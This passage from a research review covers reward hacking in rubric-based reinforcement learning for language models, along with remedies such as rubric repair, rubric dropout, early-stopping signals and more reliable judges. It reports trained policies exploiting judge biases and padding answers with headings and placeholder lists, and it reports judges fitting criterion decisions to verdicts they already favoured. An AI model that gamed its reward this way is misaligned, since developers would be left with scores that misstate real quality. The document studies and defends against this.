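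In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge. This let them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when the policy began to exploit each bias.

### Repairing the rubric

Some remedies improve the rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, looks for defects that a policy could exploit. Unnecessary items are one such defect. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is "Canberra" and the rubric has one item for correctness and two for style, all with equal weight. A wrong answer that meets both style items scores 2/3, while a plain "Canberra" scores 1/3.

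They propose keeping an item only if meeting it improves answers in two tests. In the first, a model writes an answer that meets the item, then edits it so that it no longer does. In the second, the model writes the best answer it can without meeting the item, then edits it to meet the item. The second test is needed because cutting something out of a finished answer often makes the answer worse, even if a good answer could have been written without it.

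Developers can also change how they combine the scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a system to answer questions about images, and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential item. Under that rule, a wrong answer about Canberra would get no reward, however good its style. They also use programs to check items where possible, and use the judge only for the rest.

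Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each training step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to make narrow tricks less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by 4 points because of a single item, and another leads by 4 because of four items worth 1 each. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2. But the single-item lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the four-item lead has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

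They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure true quality on separate benchmarks. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Best score | Late score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the items dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
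| Science, about half the items dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

With the full medical rubric, the stronger judge's score peaked at around step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. Reward models show the same pattern of overoptimisation. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The late science score with dropout is 10 points below the best score with the full rubric, so a developer who knew when to stop training would have little need for dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to tell when to stop without consulting a panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it answer, and measure how likely it would have been to write those answers without the rubric. In every run, that likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's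 score kept rising until the end or very near it.

### Making the judge more reliable

A judge that writes out its reasoning can still reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as the R-Align experiments showed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In one example, the judge preferred the better account of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accounts accurate, although a human reviewer had found errors in the worse one. The researchers blame the comparison format, in which a model can often guess the right verdict because there are only two. They trained better judges by also rewarding critiques that made the same main points as human reviewers.

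In November 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied a similar idea to each criterion. Their judge writes a rubric, compares the two answers on each criterion, and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on single criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, apparently because the judge was adjusting its decisions on them to match a verdict it was already likely to give.

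To prevent this, they trained a second model to compare answers on one criterion at a time. This model isn't given the judge's other decisions or its verdict, so it can't copy them. They rewarded the judge for agreeing with the second model and also trained it towards good reference rubrics. Accuracy rose to 65.8% on single criteria and 76.7% on verdicts.

Training on the judge's choices also produced a slightly better policy. In the set-up used for the checklist comparison, that policy scored 56.6 on Arena-Hard and 42.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1 and 41.5 for the policy trained with the Skywork reward model. Because the new judge was trained on preference data, some of it Skywork's, it is better described as a reward model that writes rubrics than as a replacement for one.

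Another paper from that month, *RAR²* (2026), deals with judges that change their minds. If a judge marks the same answer differently on different tries, two equally good answers can receive different rewards by chance. Let φ be the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer, and let K be the number of verdicts averaged. The share of the variation in average verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

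K · φ / (1 + (K − 1) · φ)

If φ is 0.2, one verdict gives a share of 20% and five give 56%. The method collects five verdicts and keeps a criterion only if this share is probably at least half or developers want to protect the criterion. On HealthBench, the judge's verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria during training. Setting the judge to choose its most likely words made it more consistent but less likely to agree with experts.

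Across five test sets, the filter raised the average score by 3.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter policy and 3.7 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria. These are rubric scores, so they don't measure faults that the rubrics omit, and the gains may not carry over to a different judge. Another method, POW3R, gives more weight to criteria that separate the policy's answers. It beat the same baseline in these tests, but it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged when Yang, Guo and colleagues tested it with a stronger judge on separate medical questions.

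### Has anyone written helpfulness down?

*RubricBench* gives the best reason to think that written criteria and a language-model judge could replace a learned score. A few sentences of criteria from an expert raised judges' accuracy from about 40–57% to 73–85%, so people can state much of what makes one answer better than another. Anyone can also read the criteria and object to one of them, whereas a reward model's score of 2.1 doesn't show what it was based on. When training goes wrong, researchers can see which criteria the policy exploited, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for more than 53,000 wrongly credited items.

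But each list covers a single prompt, so someone has to work out what matters for each new prompt. Choosing good criteria is difficult even for capable models. Yang, Pan and colleagues added a plausible but harmful item to rubrics from HealthBench and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose correctly 40% of the time when it read the rubrics, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them. Similarly, it was easier to judge the backflip than to write a rule for it.

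Another reading is that the learned score has only moved into the judge, a neural network that learned from data how to tell whether a reply is clear or considerate. The checklist paper shows how soon a list comes to depend on such learned distinctions. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers responded by adding an item with the maximum weight to every list. It required, among other things, a tone suited to the context, but they didn't define a suitable tone, leaving that to the judge.

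The judge also affects how much each criterion counts, so inspecting the written weights isn't enough to tell how much influence each one has. Suppose the judge's average score for "offers an opening sentence" is 0.95 when a reply does so and 0.05 when it doesn't, while for "is considerate" the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, so with equal written weights the first criterion has 4.5 times as much influence on the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this effect and tried to remove it by rescaling the scores. In one test, rescaling reduced the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, partly because it magnified the noise in the vaguer criteria.

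For training, the second reading fits the evidence better. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubrics the same and changed only the judge. The policy trained with one judge got worse, while the policy trained with the other kept improving. If the rubrics had been enough to define helpfulness, the choice of judge would have mattered much less. Written criteria give developers direct control over the parts of helpfulness they can name. For the flatmate question, they can require an opening sentence, but they still rely on the judge to recognise one that would start a fight.
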